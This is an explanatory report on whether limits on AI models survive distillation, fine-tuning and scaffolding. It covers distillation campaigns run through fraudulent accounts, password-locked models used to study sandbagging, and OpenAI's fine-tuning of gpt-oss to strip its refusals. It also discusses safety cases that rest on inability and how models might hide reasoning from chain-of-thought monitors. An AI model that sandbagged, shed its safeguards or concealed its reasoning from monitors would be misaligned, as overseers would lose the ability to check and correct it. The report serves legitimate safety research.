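In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, violating Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted |
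|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, use of tools |

MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1%. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples to teach a model to reason at length, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have been very useful, though they may have added little if its model already reasoned well. Anthropic says that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can provide rewards for reinforcement learning, and that some distillers use a model to write new training tasks.

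OpenAI made a similar accusation that month. According to Just Security, an online publication on security and law, the company told a US House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Later in the year, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported another campaign, which aimed to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI saw the first signs in early July and announced on September 30 that it had disrupted the campaign.

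In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited "early evidence" that new defences had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. A Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), also quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers were getting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. A 10- to 100-fold reduction is the same as a 90 to 99% reduction, so the second figure isn't separate support for the first.

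If the 16 million exchanges in the February report had fallen by the same percentages, 160,000 to 1.6 million would have remained. DeepSeek trained its six R1 students on about 800,000 examples. This comparison is very rough, because an exchange may yield no usable example and the October figures concern a later period, but it shows that a reduction of 90% or more can leave a distiller with a large training set. Anthropic can also count only the harvesting it detects, so if distillers became better at hiding, its defences would look more effective than they are.

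### What the company reports can show

Unlike outside researchers, the companies have records of who sent what to their models. They can use these records to establish how many suspicious requests arrived, when they arrived and what they were about, but linking the requests to a particular company takes further judgement. Anthropic says it made these links with high confidence, using technical data and in some cases evidence from other firms. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described the 16 million interactions as ones that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts".

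The companies also have a stake in how people read these reports. They compete with the firms they accuse, and hiding a model's reasoning protects their business as well as the public. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips, and its February report argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. The report says the rapid progress of these Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Just Security similarly concludes that China's apparent gains in efficiency didn't come from engineering alone.

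The number of exchanges doesn't show how much of a rival's progress came from them. Anthropic doesn't report any student model's scores before and after training on Claude's outputs, or compare a student with a similar model trained on other data. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax may also have improved their models through their own research and other data.

The distillers' behaviour gives some indirect evidence that they valued the data. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. It probably wouldn't have done this if it thought the outputs were useless. But MiniMax could have been wrong about their value, and its behaviour doesn't show how large the benefit was.

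Controlled experiments show why a comparison group matters. In the experiment by Molfetta and colleagues, most of the mathematics gain after search distillation also appeared without search. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, found an even clearer case in financial reasoning. A student trained on the outputs of a more advanced Chinese model reached the same score as one trained on outputs from the student's own starting model. Without the second student, it would have been easy to attribute the first one's improvement to the teacher by mistake. Yu and colleagues work for CTGT, a company that offers AI systems to financial firms, so this result also comes from an interested party. It covers only one field, and R1's students show that a strong teacher can matter a great deal in another.

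The same study tested whether a student inherits its teacher's restrictions. The Chinese teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive to China than on matched questions about other subjects. The students trained on its outputs stayed at the level of the American model they started from. This fits Anthropic's warning that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, although political censorship and protection against dangerous requests may not transfer in the same way.

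However, a student model can inherit a compute limit if its training examples reflect that limit. An outsider who collected only reasoning that a provider had cut short might train the provider's limit into the student. Zavidnyi and colleagues saw a similar effect with artificially shortened solutions.

Even a good measurement of what a student model learned from Claude wouldn't show how far behind its developer would be without Claude, because many other teachers are available. Distillation is standard industry practice. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by a developer of the open Olmo models, says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models and that Olmo learned from a mixture of open and closed ones. The effect of cutting off access to one company's model therefore depends on how much worse the next best teacher is.

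## Tests of limits put into models on purpose

Researchers sometimes build a limit into a model and then attack it, or attack their own model's safeguards before release. In these tests, one training example was often enough to bring back an ability hidden behind a password. Less than $100 of computing restored most of what models had lost when researchers removed a subject from their training data. No published test seems to cover a compute limit, but the nearest evidence suggests that a trained habit of short reasoning could take little training to undo.

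### Hidden abilities

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers can use the password to see what the model could do all along, then try to get the same performance without it. Making a locked model takes three steps:

1. Collect good answers from a strong model and poor answers from a much weaker one.
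2. Add the password to every problem that comes with a good answer, and leave it off every problem that comes with a poor one.
3. Train the strong model on both sets, so that it imitates the weak model unless it sees the password.

Fine-tuning without the password quickly removed most of these locks. In programming and competition mathematics, where answers are long, a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because the model learns less from a one-letter answer. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

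Poor demonstrations from a weaker model worked less well, however many there were. The locked models improved but stayed below their level with the password. An outsider would have the same problem with an ability that no available person or model could demonstrate.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It was less reliable than training on good demonstrations because the locked model had to produce some correct answers by itself. In mathematics, the locked model had learned to imitate a model that was very bad at the problems, so there were few correct answers to reward. Reinforcement learning failed completely when the lock made the model produce random tokens.

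These locks came from fine-tuning a finished model. In a small experiment with 18-million-parameter models, locks present from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to undo, though the number was still small. The main result also holds for larger models. Taylor, Black and colleagues found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that one correct demonstration restored the full performance of locked models with 70 billion parameters.

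A password lock is a simple rule that researchers train in directly, so abilities hidden in other ways might be harder to recover. Training can also hide reasoning by accident, as Sheikh (2026) found with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*. Sheikh trained one version on 579 of the model's own mathematics solutions, about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions, once each. Both versions solved about 95% of a set of competition problems. Sheikh then trained both for 20 more updates (small adjustments of the weights) on puzzles whose example answers contained no reasoning.

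Afterwards, the version that had seen the same solutions repeatedly solved only 22.5% of the problems, even when software started its reasoning for it, while the other version still solved 94.8%. Adding "Wait" when the weakened model stopped early recovered only 6.5% of the difference. Five training updates on the model's own solutions to new problems restored nearly all the lost accuracy. Twenty updates on examples of reasoning with almost no mathematics worked about as well, so the model hadn't forgotten its mathematics.

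"Wait" also did little in the token-limit experiment by Zavidnyi and colleagues described earlier. Sheikh's result shows that such a failure doesn't rule out recovery through a small amount of training. The two cases may differ, though, because Zavidnyi and colleagues thought their training had compressed the reasoning itself.

Other studies have found reasoning abilities that models had but didn't use. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four open-weight reasoning models on chemistry answers that included no separate reasoning. The models soon wrote usable reasoning much less often, but in several tests they were still accurate when they did. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) describes a way to transfer chain-of-thought behaviour between models. The receiving models wrote longer answers, and at two model sizes their accuracy came within about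 2% of that of a version with full further training.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, to refuse dangerous requests. It also filtered hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

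The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 hacking exercises with a command line. They mainly compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" risk threshold in both fields. In biology, "High" means that a model can meaningfully help novices create known threats.

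| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Four internal biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Generally the best, often by little |
| Outside biology tests | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Hacking exercises | Worse | No comparison |
| Simulated networks | Both at 0% without hints | No comparison |

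Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Training on hacking made little difference, because the model already complied with hacking requests and rarely benefited from browsing. Its failures more often came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging its time or abandoning a promising approach.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* states that the findings contributed to the decision to release the model. The findings suggested that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models without substantially advancing the frontier.

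The comparison with other open-weight models probably makes gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other models the same training. But they may also have underestimated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. They acknowledge that they used fairly small training sets and simple scaffolds, and that training on the filtered documents might have helped. People can still download the weights and combine the model with better scaffolds and teachers than existed in 2025.

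METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. The review was narrow, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval.

The test also gave some evidence that partial filtering, which had halved gpt-oss's biology data, had little effect. OpenAI's o4-mini had not had its biology data reduced in this way, but it performed about as well as gpt-oss on biology tests once neither model refused.

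### Knowledge left out of training

Stricter filtering of training data can remove much more knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. Their strong filter removed the 8 to 9% of documents that contained several terms related to biological threats. The filtered models scored at about chance level on one test of knowledge about those threats and lost no measurable ability elsewhere.

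The researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of text on the removed subject. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this fine-tuning as models protected by earlier methods that add safeguards after training. In a University of Oxford (2025) announcement, co-author Stephen Casper said the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

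O'Brien and colleagues tested their filter only against a cheap attack, so their experiment doesn't show that it would withstand one costing a few hundred dollars. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of one such fine-tuning run at about $50. The two groups also read the results differently. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant to fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens, while Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues read the results as showing that up to 305 million tokens restored the lost performance.

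Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering viral proteins out of the training data for protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They trained models of five sizes, with and without the filtering. In one test, they compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the average correlation by 0.124 for viral proteins and barely changed it for others.

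Filtering had a larger effect in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it. Most of the loss in the largest model came from a single family of viruses, so the average doesn't show how much the effect varied between families.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the mutation predictions and the ability to fill in viral sequences. The table shows the cost of this computation at the study's price of $4 per hour for an Nvidia H100 processor.

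| Parameters | Cost to restore sequence prediction | Cost to restore mutation prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | about $1 | under $1 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

Every model recovered within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in its original training. These figures leave out the work of finding and preparing the data, which is small for proteins, whose sequences are mostly public, but could be large for other subjects. The tests measure how well models predict properties of proteins, not their ability to cause harm.

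The amount of retraining needed rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found a less encouraging trend in language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training. Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies scaled their models. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, while the protein models all had the same amount.

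The filtering method also affects how much a model is limited. When Rathi and Radford removed individual medical tokens, their largest model was only as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. When they removed whole documents, the difference was only about 30 times. Restoring the medical knowledge also took 13 times as many training tokens after token removal as after unlearning, a method that tries to remove a subject from a finished model.

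### What recovery takes

These studies cover abilities that are hidden, abilities that a model has had little training to use, and abilities that are missing because the model was never trained on the relevant data.

| Ability | Why the model didn't show it | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, 7 billion parameters | Password lock | Often one demonstration |
| Mathematics, 9 billion parameters | Later training suppressed its reasoning | Five training updates |
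| Long reasoning, 32 billion parameters | No training in it | 1,000 worked solutions, about $28 |
| Knowledge of viral proteins, 3 billion parameters | Filtered training data | Up to 1.4 billion tokens, $47–79 |

The third row is the s1 experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues, priced at the same $4 for each of its seven processor-hours. The last two rows have similar computing costs but very different data requirements. Bringing out reasoning took a thousand examples, while restoring the missing knowledge took up to 1.4 billion tokens on the right subject.

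Sheikh also taught the 9-billion-parameter model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens, a skill it almost entirely lacked. Training on worked solutions from a separate program raised the share of problems it solved from 0.2% to 66.3%. The model learned this new procedure only partly in a full round of training, whereas five updates had almost completely restored the suppressed mathematics.

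The gpt-oss test shows that going beyond a model's existing ability can be much harder than removing its refusals. Removing refusals was easy, but OpenAI's own training methods couldn't bring the model up to o3's level in hacking.

### From knowledge to computation

To restore missing knowledge, an outsider has to find it in a dataset or a document. Missing computation can come from running the model again, and the model can also write its own training examples, as in Sheikh's recovery experiment. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to data filtered out of training, but the developer of a compute-limited model may have no comparable data to withhold.

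Running a model again helps only if the model or its scaffold can use the extra computation. Wallace and colleagues found that majority voting didn't improve the fine-tuned gpt-oss on a multiple-choice biology test. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would risk detection on a live system.

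Some limits on planning also seem to survive fine-tuning. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested latent planning, which means planning without writing down the steps. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still failed at a depth of four steps, as did a model trained from scratch. Much larger models did only slightly better. This kind of limit matters most when the model has to answer immediately.

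*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found a limit that remained even when the model wrote out its steps. It fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 perfect solutions to puzzles that involve reordering a list by swapping items. The gains from this training shrank as the puzzles required more swaps and almost disappeared beyond 40. The paper presents this as evidence that the model's architecture sets the limit.

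Accumulating errors could produce a similar pattern, because with 95% accuracy per swap, only 13% of attempts at 40 swaps would succeed. The test also covered only one model and one set of training examples. A scaffold that checked each swap or used a separate call for it might complete more swaps, as in the million-step experiment by Meyerson and colleagues.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a limit on reasoning length or planning depth into a model as a safeguard and then tried to remove it. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes fairly close. It trains a small model to think for the number of tokens specified in the prompt, up to 4,000, while rewarding safe answers. But anyone who controls the prompt can ask for longer reasoning.

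Researchers could run a direct test by making three limited versions of an open-weight model that reasons well at length. The first would learn to imitate a weaker model's short answers, as in a password lock without the password. The second would learn by reinforcement learning under a strict token limit, as in the experiment by Zavidnyi and colleagues. The third would have the same architecture but train from scratch on data without long worked solutions, to test whether a limit present from the start lasts longer.

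A separate team with a fixed budget would then attack each version, starting with the cheapest methods:

1. Force the model to keep reasoning, or split each task among several calls.
2. Fine-tune it on its own correct solutions, in amounts from a single example to many thousands.
3. Fine-tune it on long solutions from a stronger model.
4. Use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

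The team would measure how much of the original model's performance the attack restored at several token budgets. The tests should include problems of adjustable length, such as the permutation task described earlier, to show whether the attack restored the ability to work through longer chains of steps or only made answers longer. The original model would need the same extra training as a control, because otherwise the team could mistake new learning for recovery.

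The results would have to include the cost of each attack, the data it required, and several training runs for each version. In Sheikh's experiments, the damage from the same kind of training varied almost fivefold between sets of repeated solutions, so a single run could make a limit look much stronger or weaker than it usually is.

The team should also measure the cost of teaching long reasoning to an ordinary base model of similar ability. If removing the limit costs more, an outsider would do better to start with the base model, and strengthening the limit would add little protection while such models are available.

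## Safety arguments that rest on inability

A developer who argues that a model is safe because it can't do something has to show that this will stay true after outsiders add scaffolds, retrain the model or train another one on its outputs. Tests of the unmodified model provide only part of that evidence. The argument matters most for open-weight models, because a developer who has published the weights can no longer restrict or monitor what people do with them. Outsiders can also change these models the most.

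### The premises

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries use them. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, compares four arguments for AI safety to four reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who can't walk (inability), may be in jail (control), or may be someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness). Alternatively, the head of a security service may vouch that the diamond is secure (deference).

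An argument that a model is safe because it is incapable of harm has to hold even if the developer publishes the weights and removes every restriction. A control argument allows for a more capable model, but it requires the developer to keep the weights secure.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. It starts from a specific threat, such as an AI system that helps a technically skilled person with no security training attack critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Nobody can safely test this on a real power grid, so testers use proxy tasks, which involve finding a string of characters hidden in a target system. They measure how well non-experts and apprentices do without the AI system, then check whether it raises non-experts to the apprentices' level.

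Reduced to its essentials, the argument has three premises:

1. The tested system can't do X. It fails the proxy tasks, and any system that could do X would pass them.
2. The tests drew out the system's full ability.
3. Nobody with access can raise that ability past the safety margin while the system is in use.

A scaffold can undermine all three premises. If the testers ran the model without a scaffold, they tested a different system from the one an outsider will use and probably didn't see the model's full ability. If they did use a scaffold, someone may later write a better one. Fine-tuning undermines the second premise when it brings out an ability the testers missed, and the third when it teaches the model something new.

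The argument can fail under distillation even if all three premises are true, because the student is a different system. A developer needs a fourth premise, that the model's outputs won't help anyone build another system that can do X. The teacher's test results are some evidence for this, since students rarely surpass their teachers through imitation alone. But a student may have more layers or a longer context window, and its owner can train it further.

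Fine-tuning is also the main evidence for the second premise. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al.) calls supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations the current gold standard. It treats a failed attempt at reinforcement learning as less informative, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes that the model happens to produce. Supervised fine-tuning can also miss an ability if the examples are too few or too similar, or if the model would solve the task differently from the demonstrators. The password-lock experiments described earlier support this concern, since demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the hidden ability.

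How much effort testers need to make depends on which attackers they are worried about. Goemans and colleagues think limited testing may be enough if the attackers are unsophisticated. If they are highly capable, testers should keep improving the prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning until further work makes little difference. Even then, a government might have a private database of software vulnerabilities that would make better training data than anything the testers have.

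### Ways the argument can fail

Goemans and colleagues mark the weak points of their template with defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each defeater was to be true.

| Defeater | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers have better training data than the testers | 73% |
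| Attacks develop faster than monitoring can catch them | 71% |
| Serious attack methods stay secret | 69% |
| Combined test scores miss real abilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Testers favour tasks that the model does badly on | 66% |
| Testers don't know about improvements made elsewhere | 62% |
| The model schemes and gets past fine-tuning | 19% |

The list is more useful than the percentages because all 50 "experts" on the panel were copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing different roles. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Barrett and colleagues also expect more work on the safety case to reduce most of these doubts.

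They also give a checklist of more general mistakes, including equivocation, where a word such as "uplift" has a stricter meaning in one part of the argument than in another. "Model" can cause the same problem. A developer might test a model in single calls and then conclude that "the model" is safe, when the conclusion has to cover any system someone could build from it.

Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. DeepMind said the model would need both basic awareness of its own situation and the ability to avoid detection about as well as the most skilled humans, and its tests indicated that the model didn't have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) praises the argument for being unusually explicit, but says it is unclear whether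 the argument covers only the language model or also scaffolds, long-term memory and tools.

DeepMind also didn't say how long the conclusion would hold, although developers are working to give models many of the abilities that DeepMind said were missing. The reviewers considered the test results moderate evidence that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use. They also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone trying to hide anything.

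When a conclusion depends on several independent claims all being true, their probabilities multiply, so considerable doubt can remain even if each claim is well supported. With seven claims that are each 95% certain, the conclusion is only about 70% certain. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in a conclusion that rests on seven claims requires about 99.3% confidence in each. Their seven claims came from one small piece of the cyber argument, about how quickly a developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim could make high confidence easier to reach.

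### Safety margins and compute-equivalent gain

Testers can't try every future improvement, so a developer needs a safety margin between what the model can do in tests and what would be dangerous. One way to measure this margin is to give the model easier versions of the dangerous task. If it fails even those, the margin is larger. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019 that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they add that it is hard to rule out that later changes, such as better scaffolds, will make AI systems dangerous, so they ask developers to show a large margin.

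Davidson and colleagues tried to estimate how much later improvements add to a model's performance. Their measure, compute-equivalent gain, expresses an improvement as the increase in training compute that would have the same effect. If a model with an enhancement does as well as a plain model trained with five times the compute, the enhancement has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

They sorted the enhancements into five kinds. The table gives one example of each, with costs relative to the original model.

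| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of original training | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that explores many attempts at a program | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
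| Choosing a solution | A verifier picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

The verifier result comes from school mathematics problems, on which a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did better than a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain of more than 5.

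The figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and most gains applied only to certain tasks. A figure can also be high because extra training hardly helps with the task, rather than because the enhancement helps a lot. For one mathematics benchmark, their method gave a gain of 1.2 million, which they considered implausible.

The measure still shows how outsiders can use up a safety margin. Suppose a model would need 30 times as much training compute to become dangerous. An enhancement with a gain of 5 would reduce the margin to a factor of 6. If gains multiplied, a second enhancement with a gain of 10 would exceed it. Davidson and colleagues suspected that gains on the same task usually overlap, but they had too little data to check.

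This 2023 survey is out of date because developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their leading models, whose starting scores already include those gains. More recent experiments, described earlier, show that outsiders can still raise those scores. In the s1 experiment, about $28 of computing raised the number of competition problems that a model solved from 8 to 15 out of 30. In the June 2026 budget study, larger token budgets added about 12 points on two benchmarks and almost nothing on some others.

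These newer results are in percentage points, and converting them into training compute would require comparable models with more training. They also suggest that a margin measured on one model may be too small for the next, because newer models usually gained more from large budgets. Davidson and colleagues had similarly noticed that larger models often benefited more from enhancements.

### Passing at one budget and failing at another

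Whether a model counts as safe can depend on its token budget. Suppose a developer considers a model safe if it solves fewer than 20 of 100 hacking tasks, and every tenfold increase in the budget lets the model solve six more.

| Tokens per task | Tasks solved | Same model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 (safe) | 17 (safe) |
| 10 million | 18 (safe) | 23 (unsafe) |
| 100 million | 24 (unsafe) | 29 (unsafe) |

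A developer who tested only the original model, with one million tokens per task, would see a margin of eight tasks. At six more tasks per tenfold increase in tokens, that margin would be gone at about 22 million tokens per task. If tokens cost $2 per million, an outsider could exceed that budget for less than $50 per task.

In this example, fine-tuning lets the model complete five more tasks, which reduces the margin to three. A token budget about three times as large would use up that margin. The original model still passes with 10 million tokens, and the fine-tuned model passes with one million. But an outsider who combines fine-tuning with the larger budget gets an unsafe model, so testing each change separately would miss the danger.

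The trend might not continue, because some models in the experiments described earlier stopped improving well before their budgets ran out. A developer can check for a plateau by testing at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test hasn't reached the limit of the model's ability.

A threshold for success also has to allow for repeated attempts. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 Anthropic policy that set a deliberately low bar, counting a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time. A model that succeeded 9% of the time would fall below that bar, but an attacker who could retry unnoticed would have an 87% chance of at least one success in 22 independent attempts.

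### Which outsiders can lift which limits

The table shows what outsiders can try at each level of access. Someone with more access can also use the methods further to the left.

| Limit | Stored outputs only | Repeated calls | Fine-tuning service | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of layers | Train a student with more layers | Add search, or feed written steps back in | Train the model to write out more steps | Add layers or loops and retrain |
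| Habit of short reasoning | Train a student, then lengthen its reasoning | Split the task into short pieces | Train on long solutions | Force the model to continue |
| Small context window | Train a student with a longer window | Store text outside the model and send parts of it | Train the model to use notes or call itself | Extend the window and retrain |
| Runtime cap | Run a student without the cap | Continue the work in new calls | No additional method | Remove the cap |

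The table has an entry for every limit under both stored outputs and repeated calls, so keeping the weights secret doesn't by itself make any of these limits permanent. But an entry means only that outsiders can try the method. A student model needs enough suitable examples, and a scaffold needs a task that it can divide or check. For instance, someone with only short answers would first have to find long reasoning elsewhere or produce it through reinforcement learning.

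A provider that sells access to a hosted model can watch for suspicious use, limit the number of calls and close accounts, so it can make a control argument as well as an inability argument. These controls work only if the provider can recognize who is calling, and the distillers that Anthropic accused in February 2026 had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The provider also can't take back answers that customers have already saved.

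Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer can't effectively take an open-weight model offline, so its safety case needs more foresight. A hosted model's safety case can include an emergency procedure for withdrawing the model when someone discovers a better scaffold. Without that option, an open-weight model needs a margin large enough to cover scaffolds that nobody has written yet.

### Is one pass too shallow for hidden planning?

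Some safety arguments rely on the narrower claim that a model can make long plans but can't do so secretly, because one pass through the network has too few serial steps. To plan far ahead, the model would have to write down part of its reasoning, where people could read it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass. They base this on a result from complexity theory about planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. Under widely believed assumptions, no circuit whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size can solve every problem of this kind.

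The result concerns arbitrary problems of growing size, but a network can do much better on familiar kinds. Training can store the results of past searches in the weights. The chess network BT4, for example, solved 58% of its five-move checkmate problems in single passes. A one-pass network may therefore act on a good plan without working it out afresh if it has learned enough about similar situations.

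The argument also depends on what the surrounding loop carries from one pass to the next. Sheffield et al. and Brown-Cohen et al. analysed several kinds of loop.

| What the loop carries | Longest hidden chain of steps |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning, text summaries or text notes | One pass |
| Text messages between agents | One pass by one agent |
| Internal numbers fed back into the network | One pass for every time around the loop |
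| Internal numbers saved in a long-term memory | No fixed limit, since each use can build on the last |
| Internal numbers sent between agents | The longest chain of messages |

An ordinary agent loop belongs in the first row. It lets the system plan for as long as its budget allows, so it removes the limit on planning but keeps the limit on hidden planning. The single-pass argument therefore supports reading what models write, but not the conclusion that they can't carry out long plans.

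Monitoring a model by reading its text works only if the text means what it appears to mean. Sheffield and colleagues count a model's text as readable if the model first learned to produce it from material that people can understand, even if later training garbles it. They chose this rule so that a developer can calculate the depth before training, and they recommend measuring readability separately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that someone who fine-tuned a model to conceal reasoning in innocent-looking text would eventually succeed. Monitoring would then fail even though the model had the same number of layers.

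Distillation might also pass on the ability to conceal messages in reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a model with many hidden steps could teach this to a shallower model, which might not have learned it under human monitoring. They want companies to disclose any training on the outputs of models with many hidden steps.

New architectures could weaken the argument without any action by outsiders. The chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than those of its predecessors. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but they think Astra plausibly has two or three times the serial depth of OpenAI's earlier models. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* found that the Google model had kept most of the benefits of readable reasoning, but warned that different training could make the internal states of future models of this type much harder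 to interpret.

### Defenders and critics of bounded systems

The case for bounded systems can allow for people combining them. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argues that very capable AI could take the form of many separate services, each doing a defined task with limited time and resources. He proposes combining these services, which together could do what a general-purpose agent does without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own. Safety then depends on what people combine the services to do.

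Drexler accepts that someone might use advanced AI to build a dangerous agent. He replies that a well-prepared world would already have equally advanced services for security and defence. Safety then depends on other people's defences rather than on one model's inability, and the argument is weaker if attacking takes far fewer resources than defending.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a different kind of bounded system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with a second part that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts would express uncertainty and have no goals in the world. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could become part of an agent.

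A simple loop can make a question-answering system act toward a goal without changing the system itself. Software queries the system for the action most likely to achieve the goal, carries it out, feeds back the result and repeats. Bengio and colleagues want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm and block it if the risk is too high. An outsider with a copy of the weights could leave the guardrail out, so the proposal also depends on who has access to the weights.

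In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern argues that people will have strong reasons to turn tool AIs into agents. A tool that waits for a human to approve every step is slower and more expensive than an agent. Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and where to use their computation. Deciding to think longer about a hard problem is one such choice.

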